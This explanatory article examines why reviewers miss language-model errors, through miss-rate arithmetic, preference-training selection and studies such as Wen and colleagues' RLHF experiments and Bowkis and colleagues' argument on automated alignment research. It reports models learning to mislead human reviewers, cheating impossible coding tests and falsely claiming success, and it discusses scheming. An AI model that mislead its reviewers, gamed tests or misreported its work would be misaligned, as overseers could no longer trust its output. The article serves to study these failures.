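# When a language model's mistakes are the ones reviewers miss

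## What does it mean for a model's errors to escape review?

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large collections of writing, that produces text in reply to text. It can answer questions, translate, summarise reports, write software and prove theorems, but some of what it produces is wrong. The usual safeguard is review, in which somebody reads the output and decides whether to accept it before anyone relies on it. An error escapes review when the reviewer accepts it as correct, and it then looks the same as any other accepted answer.

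The number of errors that escape review depends on how many the model made, what kind they were, and how skilled the reader is. If two models are wrong equally often and have the same reader, the reader can still miss three times as many errors from one as from the other.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

A *claim* is any piece of output that is either right or wrong, such as an answer to a question or a program for a stated job. A *justification* is the reasoning or explanation that the model often shows with its claim. The *reviewer*, usually a person but possibly another model, decides whether to accept the claim. *Ground truth* is the correct verdict on the claim, and it has to come from a better method than the review under study. That method might be extensive testing for a short program, or several people working without a time limit for a reading question. Counting escaped errors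 requires ground truth because the reviewer, by definition, did not notice them.

Four rates describe what happens in review. The *error rate*, e, is the share of a model's claims that are wrong before anyone checks them. The *catch rate* is the probability that the reviewer rejects a wrong claim. A reviewer with a catch rate of 80% rejects about 80 out of 100 wrong claims. The *miss rate*, m, is one minus the catch rate, so this reviewer's miss rate is 20%. The *false alarm rate*, f, is the probability that the reviewer rejects a correct claim.

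A single accuracy score for the reviewer combines how often they accept correct answers with how often they catch errors. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the reviewer accepts everything without reading it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reviewer's verdicts are then also right 90% of the time. Yet the reviewer's catch rate, the share of the model's errors they reject, is zero.

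Researchers often measure catch rates using *planted errors*, which they insert themselves, rather than *natural errors*, which an author or a model makes without being asked to. Planting errors lets researchers know where every mistake is. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Seven errors got past every system, and all seven were omissions. Litvak acknowledges that the planted errors may not resemble natural ones. The study also did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly everything could have scored well.

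### Three models and one reviewer

The number a user of reviewed output needs is the share of accepted claims that are wrong. It follows from three of the rates. A claim is wrong and accepted with probability e·m. It is correct and accepted with probability (1 − e)(1 − f). Everything the reviewer accepts falls into one of those two groups, so the share of accepted claims that are wrong is

e·m / (e·m + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

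If the reviewer accepts everything, m is 1 and f is 0, and the formula returns e: review has changed nothing. If the reviewer misses nothing, the result is zero. Real reviewers fall in between, and there the value of m matters a great deal. (The same two numbers, m and f, fix the *likelihood ratio* of an acceptance, which is how much more probable acceptance is if the claim is true than if it is false.)

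The miss rate m is an average over errors that reviewers rarely miss (*obvious errors*) and errors they often miss (*subtle errors*), so it depends on how many of each the model makes. Suppose a reviewer who misses 5% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones, with a false alarm rate of 5%, checks 1,000 claims from each of three invented models.

| Per 1,000 claims | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
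| Obvious errors | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Error rate before review | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Average miss rate | 20% | 65% | 80% |
| Wrong claims accepted | 20 | 65 | 32 |
| Correct claims accepted | 855 | 855 | 912 |
| Share of accepted claims that are wrong | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.4% |

The reviewer misses 4 of model A's 80 obvious errors and 16 of its 20 subtle ones, and accepts 855 of its 900 correct claims. So 20 of the 875 accepted claims, or 2.3%, are wrong. Model B has the same error rate and the same reviewer, but 20 of its errors are obvious and 80 are subtle, so the reviewer accepts 65 wrong claims.

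Model C makes fewer than half as many errors as model A, so it would rank higher on any test of raw accuracy. But its output is less reliable after review, with 3.4% of accepted claims wrong, against 2.3% for model A, because all of its errors are of the kind this reviewer tends to miss. If that remained true, model C would have to make only about 27 errors per 1,000 claims for its reviewed output to be as reliable as model A's.

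False alarms waste good work but have little effect on the reliability of the claims that remain. If the reviewer never rejected a correct claim, the figure for model A would be 2.2% instead of 2.3%.

A more accurate model does not have to end up like model C. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, had students in Japan correct a machine translation of a short English text about Steve Jobs, repeating a 2014 experiment with Google's newer system in place of the old one. The old system's translation contained 31 major errors, and students corrected 77.7% of them on average, leaving 6.9. The new system's translation contained 10, and students corrected only 68% of them, leaving 3.2. Fewer errors remained because the initial number had fallen by two thirds, while the share that students failed to fix had risen by less than half.

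The fall in the correction rate is uncertain because the two groups of students were different, they worked on only one text, and Yamada's conclusion reports no significant difference between the rates. The correction rate can also understate how many errors students caught, since a student may notice an error but fail to fix it. For example, where the new system had translated "credited" as "became a member", some students replaced it with "invested money", which is also wrong.

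### Subtle to whom?

The miss rate m is an average over the errors a particular model makes, so it depends on both the model and the reviewer. Measuring the reviewer above on model A's output would give a miss rate of 20%. Applying that rate to model B would predict that 2.3% of accepted claims are wrong, but the true share is 7.1%, even though the reviewer has not become any worse.

In medicine, a reviewer's catch rate corresponds to the sensitivity of a test, which can vary with the patients tested, although doctors often treat it as a fixed property of the test. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) compared patients with stomach complaints in Portugal and Mozambique. Pathologists examined stomach tissue under the microscope for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and a DNA test served as ground truth. Among patients whom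 the DNA test showed to be infected, the pathologists found the bacterium in 100 of 104 in Portugal (96.2%) and 63 of 95 in Mozambique (66.3%). The same pathologists used the same grading criteria for both groups. Sensitivity was probably lower in Mozambique because the infections there were sparser. Among the cases that both methods detected, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique, compared with 5.0% in Portugal. When a test performs differently in different populations because the cases differ, this is called the spectrum effect (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*).

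A language model's errors are also a population of cases, and there is some evidence that the mix of errors depends on who or what wrote the code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automatic checkers over code by people and by several models. In Python, over 56% of the problems found in human code involved the interfaces between parts of a program, while those found in the models' code mostly involved assignment, such as unused arguments. The comparison covers only faults that a tool can flag, so it doesn't show whether people would miss a model's mistakes more often than a person's. But it does give a reason not to assume that a reviewer misses errors in a model's code at the same rate as in colleagues' code.

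Reviewers vary at least as much as errors do. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested a range of AI reviewers on scientific papers containing planted errors, which were graded from subtle to blatant. The strongest caught 57–73% of the errors at the subtle end. The weakest caught under 5% even of the blatant ones, so nearly every error was in effect subtle to them, whatever its grade.

Whether an error counts as subtle depends on how the review is done, even for the same reviewer. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two AI reviewers caught 12.1% of errors, which rose to 22.2% on the same manuscripts when they were explicitly told to verify what they read. They caught fewer when the manuscripts' figures were added to the text. People's results presumably also vary with how much time they have and whether they can run the code or open the cited source. Expertise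 matters too. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests experiments on tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a layperson cannot, because the specialist can then supply the ground truth. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a qualitative study of people evaluating model answers, goes further and treats an undetected error as a joint product of plausible text and the reader's shortcuts. That puts it strongly, since a claim is false no matter who reads it, but how subtle the error is does depend on the reader. Calling an error subtle therefore means little without specifying the reviewer, the time limit and the tools available.

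### Three separate claims

People who worry about escaped errors tend to run three ideas together. They need different evidence, and one of them needs hardly any.

Review catches some kinds of error more readily than others, so the errors that survive it are disproportionately the ones that are hard to catch. This is true of any imperfect filter with uneven catch rates, whether or not AI is involved. In the example, subtle errors make up 20% of model A's mistakes before review and 80% of those that survive it. A workplace could test for this by counting each kind of error before and after review, checked against ground truth. Comparin and Mendes made such a count for translations from English into Italian. According to Yamada's summary, human editors fixed 85% of the machine's errors, and a relatively high number of those that remained were errors of meaning, while errors of fluency had declined.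 This doesn't make review harmful, and model A's reviewer still cuts the share of wrong claims from 10% to 2.3%.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that models make more subtle errors than human authors do, at least in AI safety research, where they expect agents' mistakes to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They infer this from how developers train models and do not measure it. To test the claim, researchers would need to collect claims by people and by models on the same tasks, hide who wrote them, give them to the same reviewers under the same time limit, and compare how often the reviewers miss errors in each group.

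Records from software projects fall short of that, though they look relevant, and the two studies here don't settle whether AI or human errors are harder to see. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed code changes in popular open-source projects after the projects had accepted them. Changes by AI agents had 1.62 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with human changes in the same projects. But more errors can escape because of a higher error rate, a higher miss rate, or no review at all, and the paper cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' proposed changes had no recorded human review. Counting fixes made within 30 days also leaves out the subtlest errors, which nobody noticed in that time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study inside one company, found no such surplus of fixes. Developers followed their AI-written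 changes with more bug fixes but also with more new features, and the difference between the two was 0.3 percentage points (p = 0.78, well within chance). The study could not link fixes to the changes they repaired, and it describes its result as suggestive.

The remaining idea is that training, or greater capability, raises the share of a model's errors that are subtle. The comparison here is between versions of a model, not between a model and human authors. Suspicion falls mostly on *preference training*, which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the language model towards outputs that the second model scores well. If raters overlook some errors, the ratings do not discourage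 them.

Evidence that training makes a model's errors harder to catch should compare errors on the same questions, because an improved model's remaining errors may be on harder ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with questions that a model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Reviewers did not know which version had written each answer, and had three minutes per reading question or ten per program. In one of the reading set-ups, they accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers from before training and 65.1% of those from after. The design is sound, but the training is in dispute. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) found that the code had cut the reading passages so short that most questions were unanswerable, which left the model little to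 learn except how to sound convincing. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repaired one set-up and also used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gain reward without becoming more accurate. They did not repeat the test with human reviewers.

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models by how well their justifications helped a reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones. The more accurate models' justifications tended to help less, mainly when the answers were wrong. The reviewers were language models, whose verdicts agreed moderately with those of 19 students in a small check. Different models also fail on different questions, which the scoring partly accounts for by separating answers a reviewer could judge without the justification from those it could not.

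A newer model can make a larger share of subtle errors than its predecessor without exceeding the share that human writers make. In Yamada's experiment, the newer translation system made a mix of errors similar to that in the students' own translations, and Yamada suggests that this similarity made its errors hard for the students to correct. The older system's untranslated words and broken syntax were easier to spot because the students seldom made such mistakes themselves.

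## Why would errors gather where review is weakest?

The arithmetic of escaped errors applies to any mix of obvious and subtle mistakes. A competent reviewer would have little trouble with a model whose mistakes were nearly all obvious. Bowkis and colleagues give the fullest argument for expecting mostly subtle mistakes instead. Their argument specifically concerns the use of AI for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.

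A leading proposal is to have AI agents do a growing share of that research. One generation of agents would study the next. People would then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, but argue that the assessment could still be confident and wrong.

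### The argument about automated research

Proving a theorem is a *crisp* task, because experts agree on what counts as success. A *fuzzy* task has no such criterion, though people can judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, people can easily see whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to define what makes it contain one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted without supporting evidence that light travelled through an aether. Alignment research is full of such tasks, since nobody can safely release an advanced system to see whether it does harm. Researchers have to test something else, such as the system's honesty in an artificial scenario, and then judge how much the result means.

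Human researchers make unnoticed errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find. The first reason they give is that agents are optimised for human approval. Training on human feedback pushes outputs towards looking correct to a human judge, which is much the same as being correct if the judge is reliable. But if judges are systematically wrong, the errors that remain will resemble the ones people miss, and further training could make them even harder to spot. Human researchers also write to satisfy referees and employers, so this argument requires that agents be under more of this pressure.

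They also expect agents to make mistakes unlike human ones. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check for it, even though it is easy to fix. Yamada, however, suggests that students struggled to correct machine translations because the errors resembled their own. Both can be true, since reviewers may overlook a familiar mistake because they would have made it themselves, and an unfamiliar one because they never thought of it. But if mistakes can be subtle either because they resemble human errors or because they don't, neither explanation is much use for predicting what reviewers will miss until somebody counts how many mistakes are of each kind. The paper gives examples of alien mistakes but no count.

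Some of the agents' arguments may be impossible for humans to evaluate because they depend on new concepts or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. A reviewer cannot see an error in such an argument, but the error escapes only if the reviewer accepts the argument anyway. A cautious reviewer could reject everything they cannot follow, but their false alarm rate on these arguments would be near 100%. So the premise matters mainly where reviewers are under pressure to accept.

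Some of that pressure comes from agents producing research faster than people can read it. This increases the number of errors in circulation and encourages reviewers to hurry, but only the hurrying changes the share of errors they miss. The damage could spread further once agents design the measures used to score other agents' work, because a flaw in one measure then affects every study that optimises for it.

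In most sciences, researchers correct many of these errors over time. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905, for example, forced physicists to give up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't safely rely on that process, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This premise concerns how long errors last and how much harm they do, not how they arise. It applies least well to everyday uses of language models, where a faulty program, for example, tends to fail sooner or later when someone uses it.

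The forecast is also about tasks harder than today's. According to the paper, many of the errors current models make in research are still relatively easy to catch.

### Hard questions

Errors could gather where review is weakest even if the model was never trained to win approval. Some questions could be hard enough that the model gets them wrong and the reviewer misses the mistake.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model gets 5% of the easy ones wrong and 35% of the hard ones. The reviewer misses 10% of the errors on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. The model's average error rate is 20%, and the average of the two miss rates is 30%, so one might expect 6% of all answers to be both wrong and accepted. The true figure is 9%, because seven errors out of eight fall on the hard questions. In general,

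share wrong and accepted = (average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance of the two,

and the covariance is positive when the questions that produce more errors also tend to have higher miss rates. Here it adds three percentage points.

The part of this explanation that concerns the model is fairly well supported. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that questions people find easy are also easy for models, but even the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions that they answered without error.

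The reviewer's role is less clear. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that a checker can reject some false claims without being able to produce the right answer, because the claims break a rule of arithmetic, contradict the evidence they cite or fail a formal specification. Rejecting others takes essentially the same expertise as answering correctly.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models check solutions. Fifteen models attempted about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged the solutions without seeing the right answers. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. On harder problems, the models rejected more of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend.

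For these checkers, difficulty raised the false alarm rate and left the miss rate roughly unchanged. Accepted answers to hard questions are still less trustworthy. If the miss rate is 30% in both cases, then with 5% of answers wrong and a 5% false alarm rate, 1.6% of accepted answers are wrong. With 35% of answers wrong and a 30% false alarm rate, 18.8% of accepted answers are wrong. Most of that increase comes from the model being wrong more often, and none of it comes from its errors being harder to catch.

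The more capable the model that wrote a solution, the less often the checkers caught its errors. Strong models' tendency to fail mostly on hard problems explains little of this, because the catch rate did not fall with difficulty. The strong models' wrong solutions seem to have been more convincing in themselves, at least to other models. The largest open model in the study had 72 billion parameters and the only closed one was GPT-4o, so these systems are old by now.

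*Hard2Verify* (2025) counts against the idea that whatever makes the author err also makes the checker miss the error. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and each judged steps correctly more often than it had written correct ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score combines right and wrong steps. A checker that approved every step would agree with the human graders on all the correct ones, so its score would equal the share of steps that were correct. Only the margin above that level reflects an ability to tell right steps from wrong ones, and it doesn't measure the share of wrong steps the model caught.

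### Text that looks right

Before raters give any feedback, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. That collection may contain many thousands of scientific references but repeat any particular one perhaps twice. The model can therefore still produce text in the form of a reference when it lacks the facts to fill it in. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the standard example, in which a model invents authors, journals and DOIs, the codes that identify published articles.

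People who don't know a subject well often give themselves away by misusing a term or getting the format wrong, and experienced reviewers learn to watch for these signs. A fluent model leaves fewer of them. However, anyone who looks up an invented article will find within a minute that it does not exist. Because the model is trained on plausible text, its errors are therefore hard to spot by reading alone but much easier to spot by looking things up. We should also expect its mistakes to look human, unlike the alien mistakes in the argument about automated research.

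### Five rounds of approval

Selecting answers by reviewer approval might make errors harder to find with each round of preference training, while hard questions and plausible text would not obviously do so. A small example shows when selection could have this effect.

Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task are correct, and reviewers approve 95% of those. Another 40% are obviously wrong, and reviewers approve 5% of them. The remaining 10% are subtly wrong, and reviewers approve 80%. Out of 1,000 attempts, reviewers approve 475 correct ones, 20 obvious errors and 80 subtle errors. Subtle errors make up 20% of all errors but 80% of the approved ones.

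Now let training reproduce each kind of attempt in proportion to how often reviewers approved it. The new share of each kind is its old share times its approval rate, rescaled so that the shares add up to one. After n rounds, the share of any kind is proportional to

p · aⁿ,

where p is its share at the start and a is its approval rate. The table follows this rule for the rates above, and again with the approval rates of correct and subtly wrong attempts swapped, so that reviewers approve 80% of correct attempts and 95% of subtle errors.

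| Rounds of training | Attempts that are wrong (original rates) | Attempts approved (original rates) | Attempts that are wrong (rates swapped) | Attempts approved (rates swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 57.5% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 17.4% | 89.8% | 22.3% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 93.0% | 22.2% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 93.8% | 32.1% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 94.5% | 52.7% | 87.9% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 94.9% | 86.1% | 92.9% |

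With the original rates, five rounds of training reduce total error from 50% to about 8%. Almost all the remaining errors are subtle, so the reviewers' miss rate rises from 20% to 80% even though the reviewers haven't changed. Subtle errors at first become more common, rising from 10% of attempts to 13.9% after one round, because as obvious errors become rarer, correct answers and subtle errors each make up a larger share of attempts. Subtle errors don't fall below their starting level until the fourth round.

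With the rates swapped, total error also falls at first, since the obvious errors still disappear, but then it climbs. By the tenth round subtle errors outnumber correct answers, which they eventually replace. This can't be seen in the approval rate, which rises in every round in both cases. Under this rule it can never fall, because each round shifts the model towards the answers reviewers approve more often.

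Real training makes small adjustments to a whole model and usually penalises it for moving far from its starting point, so the number of rounds here is not meaningful. Whether subtle errors become more or less common relative to correct answers depends on which of the two reviewers approve more often. If they approved both equally often, training would remove the obvious errors and leave one subtle error for every five correct answers, the same ratio as at the start.

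The original rates are enough to argue that the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers tend to miss, but we need the swapped rates to argue that training for approval eventually makes a model worse.

### When would reviewers prefer the mistake?

A reviewer who cannot tell a subtle error from a correct answer approves both equally often. For the reviewer to approve the error more often, something about it has to appeal to them more than the correct answer does.

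Errors may gather where review is weakest because reviewers favour answers that sound confident or agree with what they already believe. *The Polite Liar* argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over an accurate one full of hedges. The blog post *When Your AIs Deceive You* adds that evaluators who see only part of what a model did can overestimate how well things went and give more favourable feedback than the work deserves. A well-hidden failure might then score higher than an honest report of partial success.

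Errors can also arise in RLHF because the preference model that stands in for human raters can wrongly predict what they would prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models on pairs of answers built to differ in superficial features, and found that they disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. The pairs targeted known weaknesses, so that isn't the rate for ordinary answers.

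The ratings themselves may be less reliable than they look. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate test, Wu corrupted half of the preferences behind a reward model and used it to pick the best of several answers. The picks were no better than random, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Corrupting half the labels destroys their information without favouring error, so this test corresponds to equal approval rates, not swapped ones. But it shows the same false reassurance as the table, in an actual reward model.

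Which tasks fall on which side depends partly on definitions. Bowkis and colleagues define hard-to-supervise tasks as ones where human judgement is systematically flawed, which already puts them close to the swapped case. It is unclear how much real work is like that. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research into three kinds: work that tries to raise a crisp number, normal science that people judge by experiments and mathematics, and conceptual research, such as philosophy, that people judge mostly by thinking about it. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, so he is more hopeful. But Bowkis and colleagues, writing a year later, argue that even a job that seems crisp, such as searching a model for bad behaviour, involves judgement about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test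 and how to read the results.

Both cases can occur within a single task. For example, reviewers of medical summaries might favour the truth on most questions and a popular misconception on a few. Training for their approval would improve the model on most questions and reinforce the misconception on the rest. Average accuracy would rise, but the remaining errors would be on the questions that the reviewers themselves get wrong.

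### An experiment and its critics

Wen and colleagues tested the optimisation premise with real reviewers. They compared outputs from models with about seven billion parameters before and after RLHF. For the reading task, QuALITY, 35 reviewers judged a model's choice between two answers, and its argument for that choice, against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For the APPS benchmark, ten students judged programs and could run their own tests. The reviewers had limited time and earned more for correct verdicts.

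| Set-up | Wrong outputs accepted | Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewards from judgements of this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, rewards from general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three set-ups. According to the paper's abstract, the rate of accepted errors rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS. In relative terms, reviewers in both accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs than before.

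The programming task shows most clearly how this could happen. In a pilot, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the reviewer's first test. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests. One of these looked better than the program the model had written before training, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, which made reviewers rely on tests instead of reading the code. On the reading task, the trained model's arguments no longer contained contradictions, and its invented evidence was more persuasive.

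A control run suggests that the reward is responsible. When the model was rewarded for actual correctness, its accuracy improved and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object to the reading experiments because text was missing, though they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The code cut the stories to 482 tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and classified roughly 86% to 88% of the cut stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

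The corrected run by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in which training did raise accuracy, used full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. It covered only the set-up with general preferences and involved no human reviewers. In a further run, they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore cannot be the whole cause of that pattern, although they say it is. The test is also narrow, because a model whose accuracy stayed flat while its arguments grew more persuasive would pass it.

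The longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have the problem. They deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to read a long text. They call the result a model organism, a system given a flaw so that researchers can study it, and maintain that the misleading was unintended. Their reason for withholding the passage is reasonable, since raters often do lack the time, but the term "model organism" is harder to accept because they had presented their set-up as "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted it with rewards designed to be exploited.

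The reading experiments are best taken as showing that when the rater cannot see the evidence and the model cannot work out the answer, training can only improve persuasion. When the text was restored, being right was the easier way to earn reward. Neither result establishes how often commercial training resembles either condition. The criticism weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write in the LessWrong version that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

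### Rewards that no person gives

Much of the training of recent models uses tasks where a program sets the reward by running tests or comparing the final answer with a known one. No human rates the answers, so this training shouldn't favour errors just because people miss them. Hard questions and plausible text can still lead to subtle errors, since neither depends on raters.

But automatic checks have blind spots too, and the same selection can favor errors there. A check on the final answer passes any reasoning that reaches the right answer, even if the reasoning is faulty. *ContextRL* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, collected responses that had passed such a check but looked faulty. People confirmed that 95.8% of them contained reasoning errors or invented details. As the share of these responses in the training data increased, up to 30%, performance fell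 on most benchmarks, most sharply on those that test reasoning. This matters for human review too, because reviewers often read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

A model can also bypass the check. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Honest work cannot pass an impossible task, just as it cannot pass a reading question without its passage. These failures are easy to recognise because the testers know beforehand that any claim of success is false.

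The larger disagreement is over tasks that no program can score. Some people expect good habits learned on checkable tasks to carry over to these, and can point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is a fuzzy task people judge reliably, so human feedback is enough to explain the skill. To test whether training on checkable tasks improves judgement on hard-to-supervise ones, someone would have to grade the hard-to-supervise work, which people do badly. Carlsmith suggests that automated researchers could start with the experimental work that people can evaluate, including experiments on how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks with strong checks to tasks with weak ones. They could then use the results to build better ways of evaluating the rest.

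## How well do reviewers catch model errors in controlled tests?

Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted one small model's wrong answers before and after training. Other experiments vary the model, the kind of error or the reviewer. Some use natural errors and others planted ones, which are only as subtle as the experimenter makes them. The broadest comparison between models uses natural errors, but most of its reviewers were language models.

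### Hard question or misleading explanation?

When a reviewer reads a justification and accepts a wrong answer, the justification may have misled them, or the question may have been too hard for them to judge. Zhu and colleagues separate these explanations by collecting two verdicts on each answer, one from a reviewer who sees only the question and answer, and one from a reviewer who also sees the justification.

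Every answer then falls into one of four cells, according to whether it is right or wrong and whether the verdict without the justification was correct. The *balanced verifiability score* is the reviewer's accuracy with the justification, worked out separately in each cell and then averaged:

v = ¼ (v[wrong, missed] + v[wrong, caught] + v[right, rejected] + v[right, accepted]).

The words in brackets describe the answer and the verdict it got without the justification. A perfect reviewer scores 1, while one who accepts everything scores 0.5 however accurate the model is, because they misjudge every answer in both wrong-answer cells.

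Suppose a reviewer checks 100 wrong answers from each of three more invented models.

| Per 100 wrong answers | Model D | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught without the justification | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Of those, still caught with it | 72 (90%) | 36 (90%) | 48 (60%) |
| Missed without it but caught with it | 6 of 20 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Total caught with the justification | 78 | 54 | 50 |

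Models E and F have similar totals for different reasons. The reviewer misses more errors from model E than from model D only because model E's questions are harder for the reviewer; the two models' justifications are equally useful. Model F's questions are as easy as model D's, but the reviewer withdraws 32 correct rejections after reading model F's justifications.

This separation is rough because a yes-or-no verdict sorts questions into only two levels of difficulty, so one model's errors can still be on harder questions than another's within the same cell. The score also gives the four cells equal weight however many answers each contains, so it is not a catch rate.

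### Seven models, five sets of questions

Zhu and colleagues scored seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH500 (competition mathematics), MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), and TruthfulQA (questions that tend to draw confident wrong answers). The reviewers were three small commercial models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The pattern is clearest in the GSM8K results.

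| Model | Accuracy | Balanced score | Catch rate for errors missed without the justification | Catch rate for errors caught without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.754 | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.779 | 0.804 | 0.595 | 0.764 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.882 | 0.788 | 0.506 | 0.768 |
| Grok-4 | 0.927 | 0.627 | 0.071 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.959 | 0.569 | 0.073 | 0.263 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.972 | 0.640 | 0.223 | 0.429 |
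| Qwen3 | 0.978 | 0.653 | 0.157 | 0.355 |

The four most accurate models have the four lowest scores, and the whole gap comes from wrong answers. When the answer was right, reviewers who saw the justification accepted it at least 88% of the time in every cell. When DeepSeek-V3's answer was wrong, they caught only 26% of the errors they had caught without the justification. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the Qwen3 model in this comparison has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the three models at the top of the table.

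Despite these figures, DeepSeek-V3's reviewed answers are still much more reliable than OLMo2's, though review contributes almost nothing to that. In a rough calculation that assumes each model's right answers and wrong answers both split evenly between their two cells, review cuts the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 24.6% to about 12.5% for OLMo2, and from 4.1% to about 3.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

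The trend is less consistent across the five benchmarks than Zhu and colleagues say. On MATH500, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and also had the highest balanced score of the seven models, 0.833. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 had the highest score and was more accurate than any of the three small models that scored lower. Some of the most striking low scores also rest on very few errors. Qwen3 answered 98% of the MATH500 questions correctly, so it made about four errors in 200 answers, divided between two cells. If the answer key were wrong on two of those questions, about half of Qwen3's "errors" would be correct answers that the reviewers were right to accept.

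The procedure may also exaggerate the trend. Reviewers who judged an answer without its justification could first write up to 256 tokens of reasoning, while those who saw the justification had to give a verdict at once. Zhu and colleagues chose this combination because it came close to how people judged. But reviewers who can't reason first can miss errors they would otherwise catch. This probably happens most on questions that take some working out, which is where a strong model's errors are likely to be.

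### Before and after preference training

Comparing different models makes it hard to separate the effects of training, size and design, so Zhu and colleagues also followed two models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, through successive stages of training. The important step is from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples, to direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

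Preference training raised Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.9% to 82.2%. Of the wrong answers that reviewers missed without the justification, they caught 71.7% with it before the training and 60.2% after. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training polishes all of a model's answers, which removes clues that would have exposed the wrong ones.

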